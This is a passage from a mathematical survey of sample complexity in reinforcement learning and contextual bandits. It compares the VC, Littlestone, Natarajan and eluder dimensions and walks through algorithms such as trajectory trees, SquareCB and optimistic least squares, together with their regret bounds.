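different ways. The logarithm of this number is roughly $d\,(H+\log(m/d))$, so the exponential number of nodes contributes only a factor of $H$. With returns between 0 and 1, Kearns and colleagues conclude that

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{H\cdot\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

trees are enough for $|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi|\le\varepsilon$ to hold for all policies simultaneously, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The policy with the highest average is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The number of states does not appear anywhere.

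The bound is on the number of trees, however, and a single tree takes 2,097,150 queries with two actions and 20 decisions. With $A$ actions and $H$ decisions, the size of a tree grows as $A^H$. Kearns and colleagues suggested building the trees lazily. A search that considers one policy at a time needs only the $H$ nodes on that policy's path in each tree, so the number of queries depends on how many policies it considers. They also noted that if only one leaf of a binary tree carries a reward, random actions take about $2^H$ tries to find it, and until then a local search has almost no information to guide it.

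In the conference version of their paper, Kearns and colleagues mention work by Ng and Jordan on a stronger simulator, which lets the learner fix all the random outcomes in advance as a list of numbers. The number of lists needed grows only polynomially with $H$. But this is also a count of random draws, and the learner must still run the simulator for each policy it evaluates.

### Random episodes

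The same authors showed that a learner can do without the generative model if it chooses all its actions at random. This is importance sampling, the method behind the $A^H$ term in the worst-case bound. If episode $i$ has total reward $R_i$, the estimate from $n$ random episodes is

$$\hat V^\pi = \frac{A^H}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\pi\text{ would have taken the actions of episode }i\}\;R_i.$$

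The weight $A^H$ makes the estimate unbiased but gives it a large variance. A single term can be as large as $A^H$ with probability $A^{-H}$ and is otherwise zero, so its mean square can reach $A^{2H}\cdot A^{-H}=A^H$. For a finite class, about $A^H\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. With two actions and 20 decisions, on average about one episode in a million matches a given policy.

The VC dimension can replace $\log|\Pi|$ here too. For two actions, Kearns and colleagues proved that the matching rules of a policy class have VC dimension $O(\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)\log H)$. Their bound for infinite classes contains $4^H$ instead of $2^H$ because the proof uses the range of the weighted returns rather than their variance.

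In the worst case, any method needs at least order $\min\{A^H,|\Pi|,|\mathcal X|A\}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which can be exponential in $H$. Jia and colleagues credit this bound to Krishnamurthy and co-authors (2016) and show that some classes need far fewer episodes. In their example, the process has $K$ states at each step, and each policy plays action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. For large $K$ the minimum in this bound is $2^H$, but about $H^3\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. No policy in this class plays action 1 twice in an episode, so the learner can restrict its random episodes to the few action sequences with at most one 1.

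These singleton policies have VC dimension 1, and so do the valve policies, which can be exponentially harder to learn. The tree that gave the valve policies Littlestone dimension 2 can serve as a decision process. It starts at reading 2, where action 0 leads to reading 3 and action 1 leads to reading 1, and each of the four policies ends at a different leaf. Li uses binary search to extend this to $2^H-1$ readings, so that each of the $2^H$ threshold policies reaches a different leaf. If one leaf gives reward 1 and the rest give 0, the learner has to try the leaves one after another.

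### Policies that ignore the state

For the valve policies, the eluder dimension is at least as large as the sample complexity. Another class is just as hard to learn, even though its VC, Littlestone and eluder dimensions are all small. Each policy in this class fixes its action for every step in advance, regardless of the state. With two actions and $H$ steps, there are $2^H$ such policies.

The class shatters a set of $H$ states, one from each step, so its VC dimension is at least $H$. The Littlestone dimension is at most $\log_2|\Pi|=H$, so both equal $H$. An eluder sequence can contain only one state from each step, because a policy's action in one state determines its action in every other state at that step. The eluder dimension is therefore also $H$, the smallest value that Hanneke's inequality allows for a class of this size.

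Now suppose the process is a binary tree in which every action sequence leads to its own leaf, and a reward of 1 is placed at one leaf chosen at random. For $H=20$ there are 1,048,576 leaves. Each episode reaches one leaf, and finding it empty rules out only the policy that leads there. The learner needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the reward, and about 944,000 to be 90% sure of naming the right policy. With a generative model, the learner can query the last step without first taking the earlier actions, but each such query still checks only one leaf.

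The process is deterministic once the reward is fixed, so a single trajectory tree gives the exact value of all 1,048,576 policies. The bound on the number of trees is correct, but all the work is in filling in that one tree.

The three dimensions of the policy class are small because they describe learning from correct labels. If a teacher named the best action at each step, $H$ answers would identify the best policy. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward for the whole action sequence, and that reward is almost always 0. The class of possible reward functions has eluder dimension $2^H-1$, because each action sequence corresponds to one action in Russo and Van Roy's example with a single rewarding action.

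| policy class | VC | Littlestone | eluder | episodes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singletons, $K$ states per step | 1 | 1 | $HK-1$ | order $H^3$ |
| thresholds on $2^H-1$ readings | 1 | $H$ | $2^H-1$ | order $2^H$ |
| fixed action sequences | $H$ | $H$ | $H$ | order $2^H$ |

The last column is for a fixed accuracy and leaves out logarithms. A policy class with a large eluder dimension can still be easy to learn, as in the first row, where $K$ can be arbitrarily large, and a class with a small eluder dimension can be hard to learn.

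The difficulty remains even in a process with a much simpler structure than a tree with many leaves. Li studied the same fixed-sequence policies in a kind of combination lock. At every step the process is in one of two hidden states, good or bad. The correct action keeps it in the good state, any mistake sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode, and only a fully correct sequence earns a reward. A learner that saw the hidden state could find the correct sequence in a number of episodes polynomial in $H$.

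Li's learner instead sees a random observation, drawn from a set of $2^H$ if the state is good and from a far larger set if it is bad. It almost never sees the same observation twice, so it cannot tell when it has made a mistake. A generative model hardly helps, because any observation the learner picks almost certainly belongs to the bad state. Li proved that any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ samples to come within 1/8 of the best value.

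### More than two actions

The VC dimension is defined for two labels, so a problem with more actions needs a substitute. Kearns and colleagues broke each action into a series of binary choices, but the usual substitute is the Natarajan dimension, which *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) defines as follows. A policy class shatters the points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ if there are two functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ that choose different actions at every one of these points and, for every subset of the points, some policy in the class matches $f_1$ on the subset and $f_2$ on the rest. The Natarajan dimension $\mathrm{Ndim}(\Pi)$ is the size of the largest shattered set. With two actions it equals the VC dimension. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) quotes an upper bound of $A(p+1)$ for linear policies with $A$ actions and $p$ features.

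Li's 2025 thesis uses this dimension to refine the trajectory-tree method. The learner queries only those state–action pairs in a tree that some policy in the class would reach. This cuts the size of a tree from order $A^H$ to at most $H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)$, where $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$, the spanning capacity, is the largest number of pairs that the class can reach at one step of any deterministic process. Up to logarithms, the number of queries is then at most

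$$\frac{H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)\,\big(\mathrm{Ndim}(\Pi)+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and every learner needs at least of order $(\mathfrak C(\Pi)+\mathrm{Ndim}(\Pi)/H)\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. The Natarajan dimension accounts for estimation and the spanning capacity for reaching the right places. The upper bound multiplies the two and the lower bound adds them, and Li does not know whether a product is unavoidable.

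### Data that already covers the problem

If someone else has done the exploring, only estimation remains. In offline policy learning with one decision, the learner receives $n$ records, each with a context, the action taken and the outcome. A theorem by Kitagawa and Tetenov, which *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) reports, makes three assumptions about a problem with two actions:

- The learner knows the probability with which each action was chosen in each context.
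- That probability is never below some $\eta>0$.
- Outcomes lie between $-B$ and $B$.

Importance sampling then yields a policy whose value falls short of the best in the class by at most order

$$\frac{B}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)}{n}}.$$

With only one decision, the weights never exceed $1/\eta$. For example, linear policies with four features have VC dimension 5, so with $B=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and 50,000 records, the bound is 0.1 times a constant.

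Hospital and government records rarely include the probability with which each action was chosen, and having to estimate these probabilities can make the shortfall shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) achieves a shortfall of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)/n}$ with "doubly robust" scores, which combine estimated probabilities with estimated outcomes so that the two errors multiply instead of adding. For more than two actions, *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) proves that for every learner there is a problem on which its shortfall is at least of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{Ndim}(\Pi)/n}$.

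The algorithm that collects the data must keep exploring, though. In the lower bound of *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021), the sum over all rounds of the minimum action probability replaces $n$. If that minimum falls as $1/t$ in round $t$, the sum is only about 14 after a million rounds.

The December 2026 version of Sakaguchi (2024), *Policy Learning for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Observational Data*, extends the doubly robust approach to several decisions. It works backwards from the last decision and chooses a policy for each stage from a given class. It assumes that outcomes are bounded and that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and later results. If the policy classes are simple enough and the auxiliary estimates converge fast enough, the shortfall decreases as $1/\sqrt n$, even when the process is not Markov.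 Sakaguchi applies the method to school records to decide whether a pupil should be in a small class in kindergarten and again in first grade. The theorem holds the number of stages fixed, so the rate does not show how the shortfall grows with the horizon.

Methods that learn value functions need a dimension for real-valued functions, such as the pseudo-dimension. Given a cutoff for each point, a function labels a point 1 if its value there is above the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way under some fixed choice of cutoffs. For 0/1 functions it equals the VC dimension. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) quotes a bound of order $WL\log W$ on the pseudo-dimension of ReLU neural networks with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers.

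In fitted value iteration, the learner fits a function to the rewards at the last step, uses it to compute targets for the step before, and repeats this back to the first step. If each step has $n$ fresh samples and the class is Bellman complete with pseudo-dimension $d$, every fit has a mean squared error of order $d/n$ on its own data, up to logarithmic factors.

To turn this into a guarantee about policies, assume that no policy visits any state–action pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do. The root-mean-square error under any policy is then at most $\sqrt{C}$ times the error on the data. Adding up the errors over $H$ steps gives a total loss of order

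$$H\sqrt{\frac{C\,d}{n}}.$$

Nguyen-Tang and Arora trace this kind of uniform coverage assumption back to Munos and Szepesvári, who analysed fitted value iteration in 2008. Their own condition is weaker. For one decision, it asks for numbers $\rho$ and $C$ such that every candidate reward function $f$ satisfies

$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[f^\star-f]\big)^{2\rho}\;\le\; C\;\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f^\star-f)^2\big],$$

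where $f^\star$ is the true reward function, $\mu$ the policy that collected the data and $\pi$ the policy to compete with. A function that fits the data well must predict the average reward of $\pi$ well, even if it is wrong about individual actions. The data need not contain any of the actions that $\pi$ takes. With this measure of coverage and the pseudo-dimension, Nguyen-Tang and Arora proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for contextual bandits, and they extended their results to Markov decision processes.

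Coverage cannot make the tree with one rewarding leaf easy to learn. Any data distribution gives some leaf a probability of at most $2^{-H}$, while the policy that heads for that leaf reaches it with probability 1. The smallest $C$ that any distribution can achieve, called the coverability of the problem, is therefore $2^H$. Li's combination lock does have a distribution with a small constant $C$, which puts half its weight on observations of the good state, but a learner cannot construct such a distribution from polynomially many queries to the generative model.

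## What does Littlestone dimension decide when the learner also acts?

The guarantees based on VC dimension all assume that contexts arrive at random. This assumption fails for a spam filter, because senders change their messages in response to what it blocks. To cover all such cases, theorists let an opponent choose the contexts. The learner then has to do well on any sequence of contexts, as in Littlestone's prediction game, even if each episode has only one decision.

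With two actions and a reward of 1 for the right one, the two problems are identical, because the learner can always tell from the reward which action was right. If the gauge on the valve can show any number between 0 and 1, the VC dimension of the valve policies is still 1, but *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) gives thresholds on this interval as an example of a class with infinite Littlestone dimension. The opponent can always show a reading between the highest one known to need a closed valve and the lowest one known to need an open valve. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) states that for any class with infinite Littlestone dimension, every learner can suffer regret proportional to the number of rounds, even if some function in the class is always right.

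### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Littlestone's learner is called the Standard Optimal Algorithm. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) extends it to any number of labels. Each node of a Littlestone tree still has two branches, but they can now carry any two different labels. At each new point, the learner still splits the remaining functions by the label they assign to it, predicts the label whose group has the largest Littlestone dimension, and then keeps the group that matches the correct label.

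At most one part can have the same dimension as the set before the split. If two did, placing their trees below the new point would give the original set a tree one level deeper than its dimension allows. A wrong prediction therefore lowers the dimension by at least 1. For the valve policies on 1,023 readings, suppose reading 100 comes first. Of the 1,024 policies, the 100 that open the valve there have dimension 6, and the other 924 have dimension 9. The algorithm predicts "closed", and if that is wrong, the dimension drops from 10 to 6.

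Random predictions hardly help the learner, since the opponent can still force at least $L/2$ mistakes in expectation, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension. If no function in the class is always right, the learner can only aim for low regret against the best one. With $A$ labels and $T$ rounds, Daniely and colleagues showed that the best possible regret lies between $\sqrt{LT/8}$ and $\sqrt{\tfrac12 LT\log(TA)}$. For the upper bound, they run many copies of the Standard Optimal Algorithm, each assuming a different set of rounds on which it will err and correct labels for those rounds. At most $(TA)^L$ copies cover all the possibilities, and one of them reproduces the best function's predictions exactly. A standard method for combining the copies' predictions then does nearly as well as the best copy, with extra regret that depends on the logarithm of the number of copies.

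### Learning only whether the action was right

With more than two actions, the learner can no longer infer the right one from a reward of 0. Daniely and colleagues define the bandit Littlestone dimension for this kind of feedback. Every node of the tree now has one branch for each of the $A$ labels the learner could guess. The class shatters the tree if, for every path, some function in the class disagrees with every guess along that path. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

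For each label $y$, the corresponding algorithm considers the functions that would remain if $y$ were wrong. It predicts the label whose remaining functions have the smallest bandit Littlestone dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least 1, so the dimension is exactly the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case.

A class of constant functions, one for each of $A$ labels, has Littlestone dimension 1 but bandit Littlestone dimension $A-1$, since the learner may have to try all the wrong labels first. The ratio between the two dimensions cannot be much larger for any class, since *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Helbertal, 2013) bounds it by order $A\log A$. An opponent who reacts to a randomized learner's guesses can force more mistakes than one who fixes the sequence in advance, but by at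 most a factor of order $A\log A$, according to *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024).

These bounds become useless if the number of labels is infinite. *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (Raman, Raman and colleagues, 2023) proved that a class is then learnable from right-or-wrong feedback exactly when its bandit Littlestone dimension is finite. This is equivalent to having a finite Littlestone dimension and a limit on how many labels the class allows at any one point. The constant functions with whole-number values fail the second condition. Their Littlestone and eluder dimensions are both 1, but a learner told only that its guesses are wrong may never find the right value.

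### From predicting rewards to choosing actions

Most bandit problems have noisy rewards, so the learner can't tell right from wrong after one try. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, showed how to handle them with any method for online regression, which predicts a number each round and then sees the true outcome. They assume that the mean reward is $f^\star(x,a)$ for some $f^\star$ in a known class $\mathcal F$, but they let an opponent choose the contexts and react to the learner. Foster and Rakhlin state their algorithm, SquareCB, for losses. For rewards, each round goes like this:

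1. See the context and predict the reward $\hat y(a)$ of each of the $A$ actions.
2. Let $b$ be the action with the highest prediction. Give every other action $a$ the probability $1/(A+\gamma(\hat y(b)-\hat y(a)))$, and give $b$ the rest.
3. Draw an action, observe its reward and pass the result to the regression method.

The parameter $\gamma$ controls how much the learner explores. With $\gamma=100$ and predictions of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 for three actions, the learner chooses them with probabilities of about 90%, 8% and 2%.

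For every possible $f^\star$, these probabilities guarantee that

$$\text{expected regret in the round}\;\le\;\frac{2A}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat y(a)-f^\star(x,a))^2\big].$$

To see why, suppose one action looks worse than $b$ by $g$ but is really better by $r$, and the prediction for $b$ is accurate. When $g$ is not tiny, the learner plays the underrated action with probability about $1/(\gamma g)$, and the prediction for that action is off by $g+r$. The last term of the inequality, which measures squared error, is then about $(g+r)^2/(4g)$. This is never less than $r$, the regret of overlooking the better action. If the action really is worse by $g$, playing it with that probability adds only about $g\cdot 1/(\gamma g)=1/\gamma$ to the expected regret, which the first term accounts for.

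Adding up the rounds and choosing $\gamma$ to balance the two terms gives a regret of order

$$\sqrt{A\,T\cdot \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)},$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ is how much more squared error the regression method makes than the best function in $\mathcal F$. For a finite class this excess is at most of order $\log|\mathcal F|$, and for linear functions with $d$ parameters it is about $d\log(T/d)$. Apart from the number of actions, the class enters the bound only through this prediction error.

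The regression method must handle any sequence, which matters even when the contexts are random, because SquareCB's earlier observations influence which actions it tries later. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) point out in *Bypassing the Monster* that efficient online regression methods exist only for particular classes. They therefore reduce the problem to ordinary regression on a fixed data set, which works when the contexts are random.

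### Littlestone trees for real-valued functions

The sequential fat-shattering dimension is a version of the Littlestone dimension for online regression. Each node of the tree carries a point and a cutoff. At scale $\alpha$, every path must have a function in the class whose value at each node's point is at least $\alpha/2$ above the cutoff if the path goes up there, and at least $\alpha/2$ below it if the path goes down. The dimension is again the depth of the deepest complete tree. For functions with values 0 and 1, it equals the Littlestone dimension, as *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (2021) notes.

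The gap between random and adversarial order is as wide here as for thresholds. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) considers functions on an interval with total variation at most $V$. Their ordinary fat-shattering dimension, in which the points and cutoffs do not depend on the path, is less than $1+V/\alpha$, but the sequential version is infinite.

*Online Nonparametric Regression* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2014) uses this dimension to prove lower bounds on the excess squared error, and a related covering number for trees to prove upper bounds. If the logarithm of that covering number grows as $\alpha^{-p}$ for some $p\le 2$, the excess error is at most of order $T^{p/(2+p)}$, and SquareCB's regret is at most of order $T^{(1+p)/(2+p)}$, which is $T^{2/3}$ for $p=1$. Foster and Rakhlin proved a lower bound with the same exponent for random contexts, using ordinary covering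 numbers. They do not have a complete answer for adversarial contexts when $p$ is above 2.

A small Littlestone dimension is enough for good decisions but not always necessary, because a wrong prediction does not always lead to a bad action. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives an extreme example in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower of unknown type responds. The class of possible rules linking contexts to types has infinite Littlestone dimension, so no learner can reliably predict the type, yet the leader can find its best policy without learning anything.

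### A policy class and several decisions

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization* (Mou, Wen and Chen, 2020) applies both Littlestone and eluder dimension to episodes with $H$ decisions. The learner has no model of rewards or transitions, but it knows a policy class that contains the optimal policy.

Their policy eluder dimension is defined using comparisons, each consisting of a state, a step and two actions. A comparison is independent of earlier ones if two policies in the class agree on all the earlier ones but differ on it. The dimension, $\dim_E(\Pi)$, is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each is independent of those before it. When only two actions are available, it is at least as large as the version defined earlier, because both policies can change from one comparison to the next, whereas the earlier version fixes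 one of them as a reference policy.

Mou and colleagues make two assumptions for processes with random transitions. The optimal policy must be unique, and at every state and step its action must be better by at least $\Delta$ than any other action that a policy in the class would take there. The learner also has a simulator that can start from any state. It keeps a set of remaining policies and a stack of undecided comparisons, and proceeds as follows:

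1. Run $N$ episodes from the start using the remaining policies. If an episode passes through states where these policies disagree, put the last such state on the stack with two of the disputed actions.
2. Take the comparison on top of the stack and run $N$ episodes from its state with each action. If a later disagreement turns up, put that on top and start this step again.
3. If none turns up, discard every policy that takes the action with the lower average return, and remove the comparison from the stack.

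The third step is safe because all the remaining policies, including the optimal one, agree on what to do after either action, so the average returns estimate $Q^\star$. Any comparison added to the stack is independent of those already settled, and the stack never holds more than $H$ comparisons because each one comes at a later time step than the one below it. Mou and colleagues conclude from these two facts that $6H+4(H+1)\dim_E(\Pi)$ rounds are enough.

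Telling apart two average returns that differ by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ episodes. The learner may also miss a disagreement that occurs too rarely to show up in $N$ episodes, but this costs at most about $1/N$, so $N$ must also be of order $1/\varepsilon$. Up to logarithms, the total number of episodes is

$$H\,\dim_E(\Pi)\left(\frac{1}{\Delta^2}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The number of states does not appear in the bound. The learner can keep a list of rejected actions, rather than every remaining policy, and check whether some policy in the class avoids all of those actions. For linear threshold policies, this check means solving linear programs.

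If transitions and rewards are deterministic, the learner needs neither the simulator nor the gap $\Delta$. It can return to a state by repeating the actions that led there, and one run gives an exact return. With total rewards of at most 1, Mou and colleagues bound the regret by

$$2(H+1)\dim_E(\Pi)+3H$$

for any number of episodes. Every episode either changes the stack or follows the optimal policy, so after a limited number of imperfect episodes the learner stops losing reward.

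### The lower bound

Mou and colleagues also state a lower bound that applies to every policy class with two actions. For any deterministic learner, they construct a deterministic process on which the regret after $T$ episodes is at least

$$\tfrac14\big(\min\{L,\,2^H,\,T\}-1\big),$$

where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension of the policy class. The policies act on features of a state, and the process is a binary tree whose features depend on the learner's behaviour. They come from a path through a Littlestone tree that always takes the branch opposite to the learner's latest action at a new state. The rewards at the leaves increase in the order of the learner's first visits, so the last leaf it reaches is the best.

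The proof has a gap because it assumes that the first action tried in a state is always the worse one. But a learner could go left once, try everything on the right and then return to the left, where it would find the best leaf. In that case the optimal policy might not belong to the class.

A different construction gives a valid lower bound on regret in terms of VC dimension. If the class shatters $d$ inputs, we can build a tree with about $d$ decision states and put a different shattered input at each. The class then contains every possible policy on the tree. One leaf gets reward 1, and the others get tiny, distinct rewards in random order. Every state has a single best action, but the learner still has to try about half the leaves on average, so its regret is of order $d$.

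### Where the two sides meet

Parities on $D$ bits, which Mou and colleagues describe as linear functions over the field with two elements, have VC, Littlestone and eluder dimensions all equal to $D$. The worst-case regret in a deterministic process is therefore between order $D$ and order $HD$, although the class contains $2^D$ policies. For thresholds on $n$ readings, the lower bound depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is about $\log_2 n$, and the upper bound depends on the eluder dimension, which is $n$.

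The larger number is far too high if there is one decision and the learner can choose the reading. The learner can then try both actions at the middle reading, discard about half of the policies and repeat. For 1,023 readings this takes 10 comparisons, each repeated about $1/\Delta^2$ times if the rewards are noisy. The questioning game that Hanneke analysed has a similar limit for any class. That limit is the product of the star number and the Littlestone dimension, and it equals 20 here. The algorithm of Mou and colleagues cannot search by halving, because it compares actions wherever a disagreement happens to occur in its episodes.

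Linear threshold policies, which choose an action according to whether a weighted sum of features exceeds a cutoff, have infinite Littlestone dimension and so infinite eluder dimension. Neither upper bound then tells us anything. Mou and colleagues get a finite number by restricting the weights to a finite set of unit vectors at least $\rho$ apart and drawing the features at random from a Gaussian distribution. Two such policies disagree on a random feature vector with probability at least $\rho/2\pi$, so after $m$ vectors they still agree on all of them with probability at most $e^{-\rho m/2\pi}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no two policies in the set agree on all of the first

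$$\frac{4\pi}{\rho}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

vectors. In 10 dimensions with $\rho=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to at most about 4,200, even though the set may contain trillions of policies. The result covers the vectors in the order they are drawn, however, and the eluder dimension takes the worst order, which could be longer.

Decision trees that ask at most $k$ yes-or-no questions about $D$ features can be learned without randomness. Each tree is a weighted sum of products of at most $k$ features, so the eluder dimension is at most the number of such products, which is 211 for $D=20$ and $k=2$.

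### Why fixed action sequences become easy

The class of fixed action sequences has eluder dimension $H$. With $H = 20$ decisions, the deterministic regret bound is therefore 900, but finding the single rewarding leaf in a tree of depth 20 took about 524,000 episodes on average.

The difference comes from requiring the optimal policy to be unique. A policy specifies an action in every state, including states that the optimal policy never visits, so uniqueness rules out ties everywhere. In the tree with one rewarding leaf, both actions earn 0 in almost every state at the last step. The algorithm would break such a tie arbitrarily and discard half of the policies, perhaps including the best one. The proof of the deterministic bound uses uniqueness to prevent this. For random transitions, the gap $\Delta$ explicitly excludes ties.

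Without ties, the learner can work backwards. The correct last action is strictly better in every state at the last step, so comparing the two actions in any one of those states identifies it for the whole class. The learner can then identify the action before it in the same way, using only $H$ comparisons in total.

This is a strong condition for a real problem. A robot that has fallen over may get no reward whatever it does next, so all actions tie in every state after the fall. In the bad state of Li's combination lock, too, all actions are equally useless.

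Once we allow ties, the Littlestone dimension gives a much stronger lower bound than the linear one. If the dimension is at least $H$, a Littlestone tree of depth $H$ can serve as the decision process, as it did for the valve policies, and the learner again needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes in the worst case.

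## How does eluder dimension bound the cost of exploration in bandits?

SquareCB's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of actions, so it is useless for a learner choosing a price or a hundred machine settings, where there may be infinitely many actions. The eluder dimension can replace the number of actions. It limits how often the learner can try an action whose reward it cannot yet predict from earlier observations. Because rewards are noisy and real-valued, the definition has to allow for small errors.

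### Independence at a scale

An action $a$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if every pair of functions $f,g$ in the class $\mathcal F$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(a_i)-g(a_i)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

also satisfies $|f(a)-g(a)|\le\varepsilon$. Otherwise $a$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of them, which means that two functions can nearly agree on everything tried so far and still differ noticeably at $a$. Russo and Van Roy define the eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$ as the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, each action is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it. For linear functions, independence at scale 0 is ordinary linear independence. In a contextual bandit, the points in the sequence are state–action pairs.

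The definition takes the largest value over all scales $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$ because the longest sequence at a single scale can get shorter as the scale gets finer. Suppose there are 80 actions, and the class consists of the zero function and 80 others, where $f_j$ is 1 at action $j$ and 0.1 everywhere else. We compare each $f_j$ with the zero function. At scale 0.9, the squared values of $f_j$ at the other 79 actions sum to 0.79, which is within the allowance of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so all 80 actions form a sequence. At scale 0.05, the allowance is only 0.0025. Every $f_j$ has a squared value of at least 0.01 at any action, so the sequence stops after one action. Taking the maximum over scales ensures that the dimension cannot decrease as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the regret bound relies on this.

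The example fixes one of the two functions in each pair as a reference, as in the comparison with stars and thresholds. Li and colleagues adopt this variant of the eluder dimension from Foster and co-authors. It is never larger than the original. As with 0/1 functions, it is at most $|\mathcal F|-1$, while the original can be as large as the number of pairs of functions, $|\mathcal F|(|\mathcal F|-1)/2$. The variant is enough for the regret bound because the learner's loss depends only on how far its predictions are from the true function.

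### Optimistic least squares

Suppose that the true reward function $f^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, that all functions in $\mathcal F$ take values between 0 and $C$, and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In round $t$ the optimistic algorithm does three things:

1. It finds the function $\hat f_t$ in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest total squared error on past rewards.
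2. It forms the confidence set $\mathcal F_t$ of all functions $f\in\mathcal F$ with $\sum_{s<t}(f(A_s)-\hat f_t(A_s))^2\le\beta$, where $A_s$ is the action it played in round $s$.
3. It plays the action $A_t$ with the highest value that any function in $\mathcal F_t$ assigns to any action.

The number $\beta$ is the squared radius of the confidence set, and it has to be large enough for the set to contain $f^\star$. To see how large, we can compare the squared errors of a wrong function $f$ and of $f^\star$ in a single round. If $\xi$ is the noise and $\Delta=f(A_s)-f^\star(A_s)$, the error of $f$ is larger by $\Delta^2-2\Delta\xi$. The first term is a steady penalty for being wrong. The second averages to zero and is small whenever $\Delta$ is small, so luck can hide the penalty only up to a fixed amount. Russo and Van Roy prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total squared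 error of $f$ exceeds that of $f^\star$ by at least

$$\tfrac12\sum_{s<t}\big(f(A_s)-f^\star(A_s)\big)^2-4\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)$$

in every round. The fitted function $\hat f_t$ has an error no larger than that of $f^\star$. For a finite class, applying the inequality to all functions at once therefore puts $f^\star$ within squared distance $8\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ of the fit, and this is the value of $\beta$. For an infinite class, the covering number replaces $|\mathcal F|$, with a small extra term for the rounding, and the confidence sets all contain $f^\star$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

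Let $U_t(a)$ be the highest value that functions in $\mathcal F_t$ assign to action $a$, and let the width $w_t$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values at the action played. If $f^\star$ lies in the confidence set, the best action $a^\star$ satisfies

$$f^\star(a^\star)\le U_t(a^\star)\le U_t(A_t),$$

so the regret in round $t$ is at most $U_t(A_t)-f^\star(A_t)\le w_t$. The learner loses much only when it plays an action whose reward is still uncertain.

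### Counting the uncertain rounds

Playing an uncertain action yields information, so it cannot happen too often. Over any number of rounds, Russo and Van Roy's counting lemma gives

$$\#\{t: w_t>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;\left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\right)\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon).$$

The proof bounds, from above and below, how many separate groups of earlier actions could have settled the value of the current one.

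For the upper bound, suppose $w_t>\varepsilon$. Then some functions $f$ and $g$ in $\mathcal F_t$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at $A_t$. If $A_t$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on a group of earlier actions, the squared differences between $f$ and $g$ on that group must sum to more than $\varepsilon^2$. Both functions are within distance $\sqrt\beta$ of the fit, so by the triangle inequality their squared differences over all past rounds sum to at most $4\beta$. Hence $A_t$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on fewer than $4\beta/\varepsilon^2$ disjoint groups of earlier actions.

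For the lower bound, let $\tau$ be the number of rounds with width above $\varepsilon$, let $d=\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$, and start with $K=\lceil\tau/d\rceil-1$ empty bins. We take the actions from these rounds in order and put each one in a bin whose contents it is $\varepsilon$-independent of. Each bin holds an eluder sequence, so it contains at most $d$ actions. Since $Kd<\tau$, some action fits in no bin. That action is $\varepsilon$-dependent on the contents of all $K$ bins, so $K<4\beta/\varepsilon^2$. The lemma follows because $\tau\le(K+1)d$.

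In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) prove the version with a fixed reference function in the same way. Their proof uses $\lfloor\tau/d\rfloor$ bins, one too many when $d$ divides $\tau$, but the lemma is correct.

### From widths to regret

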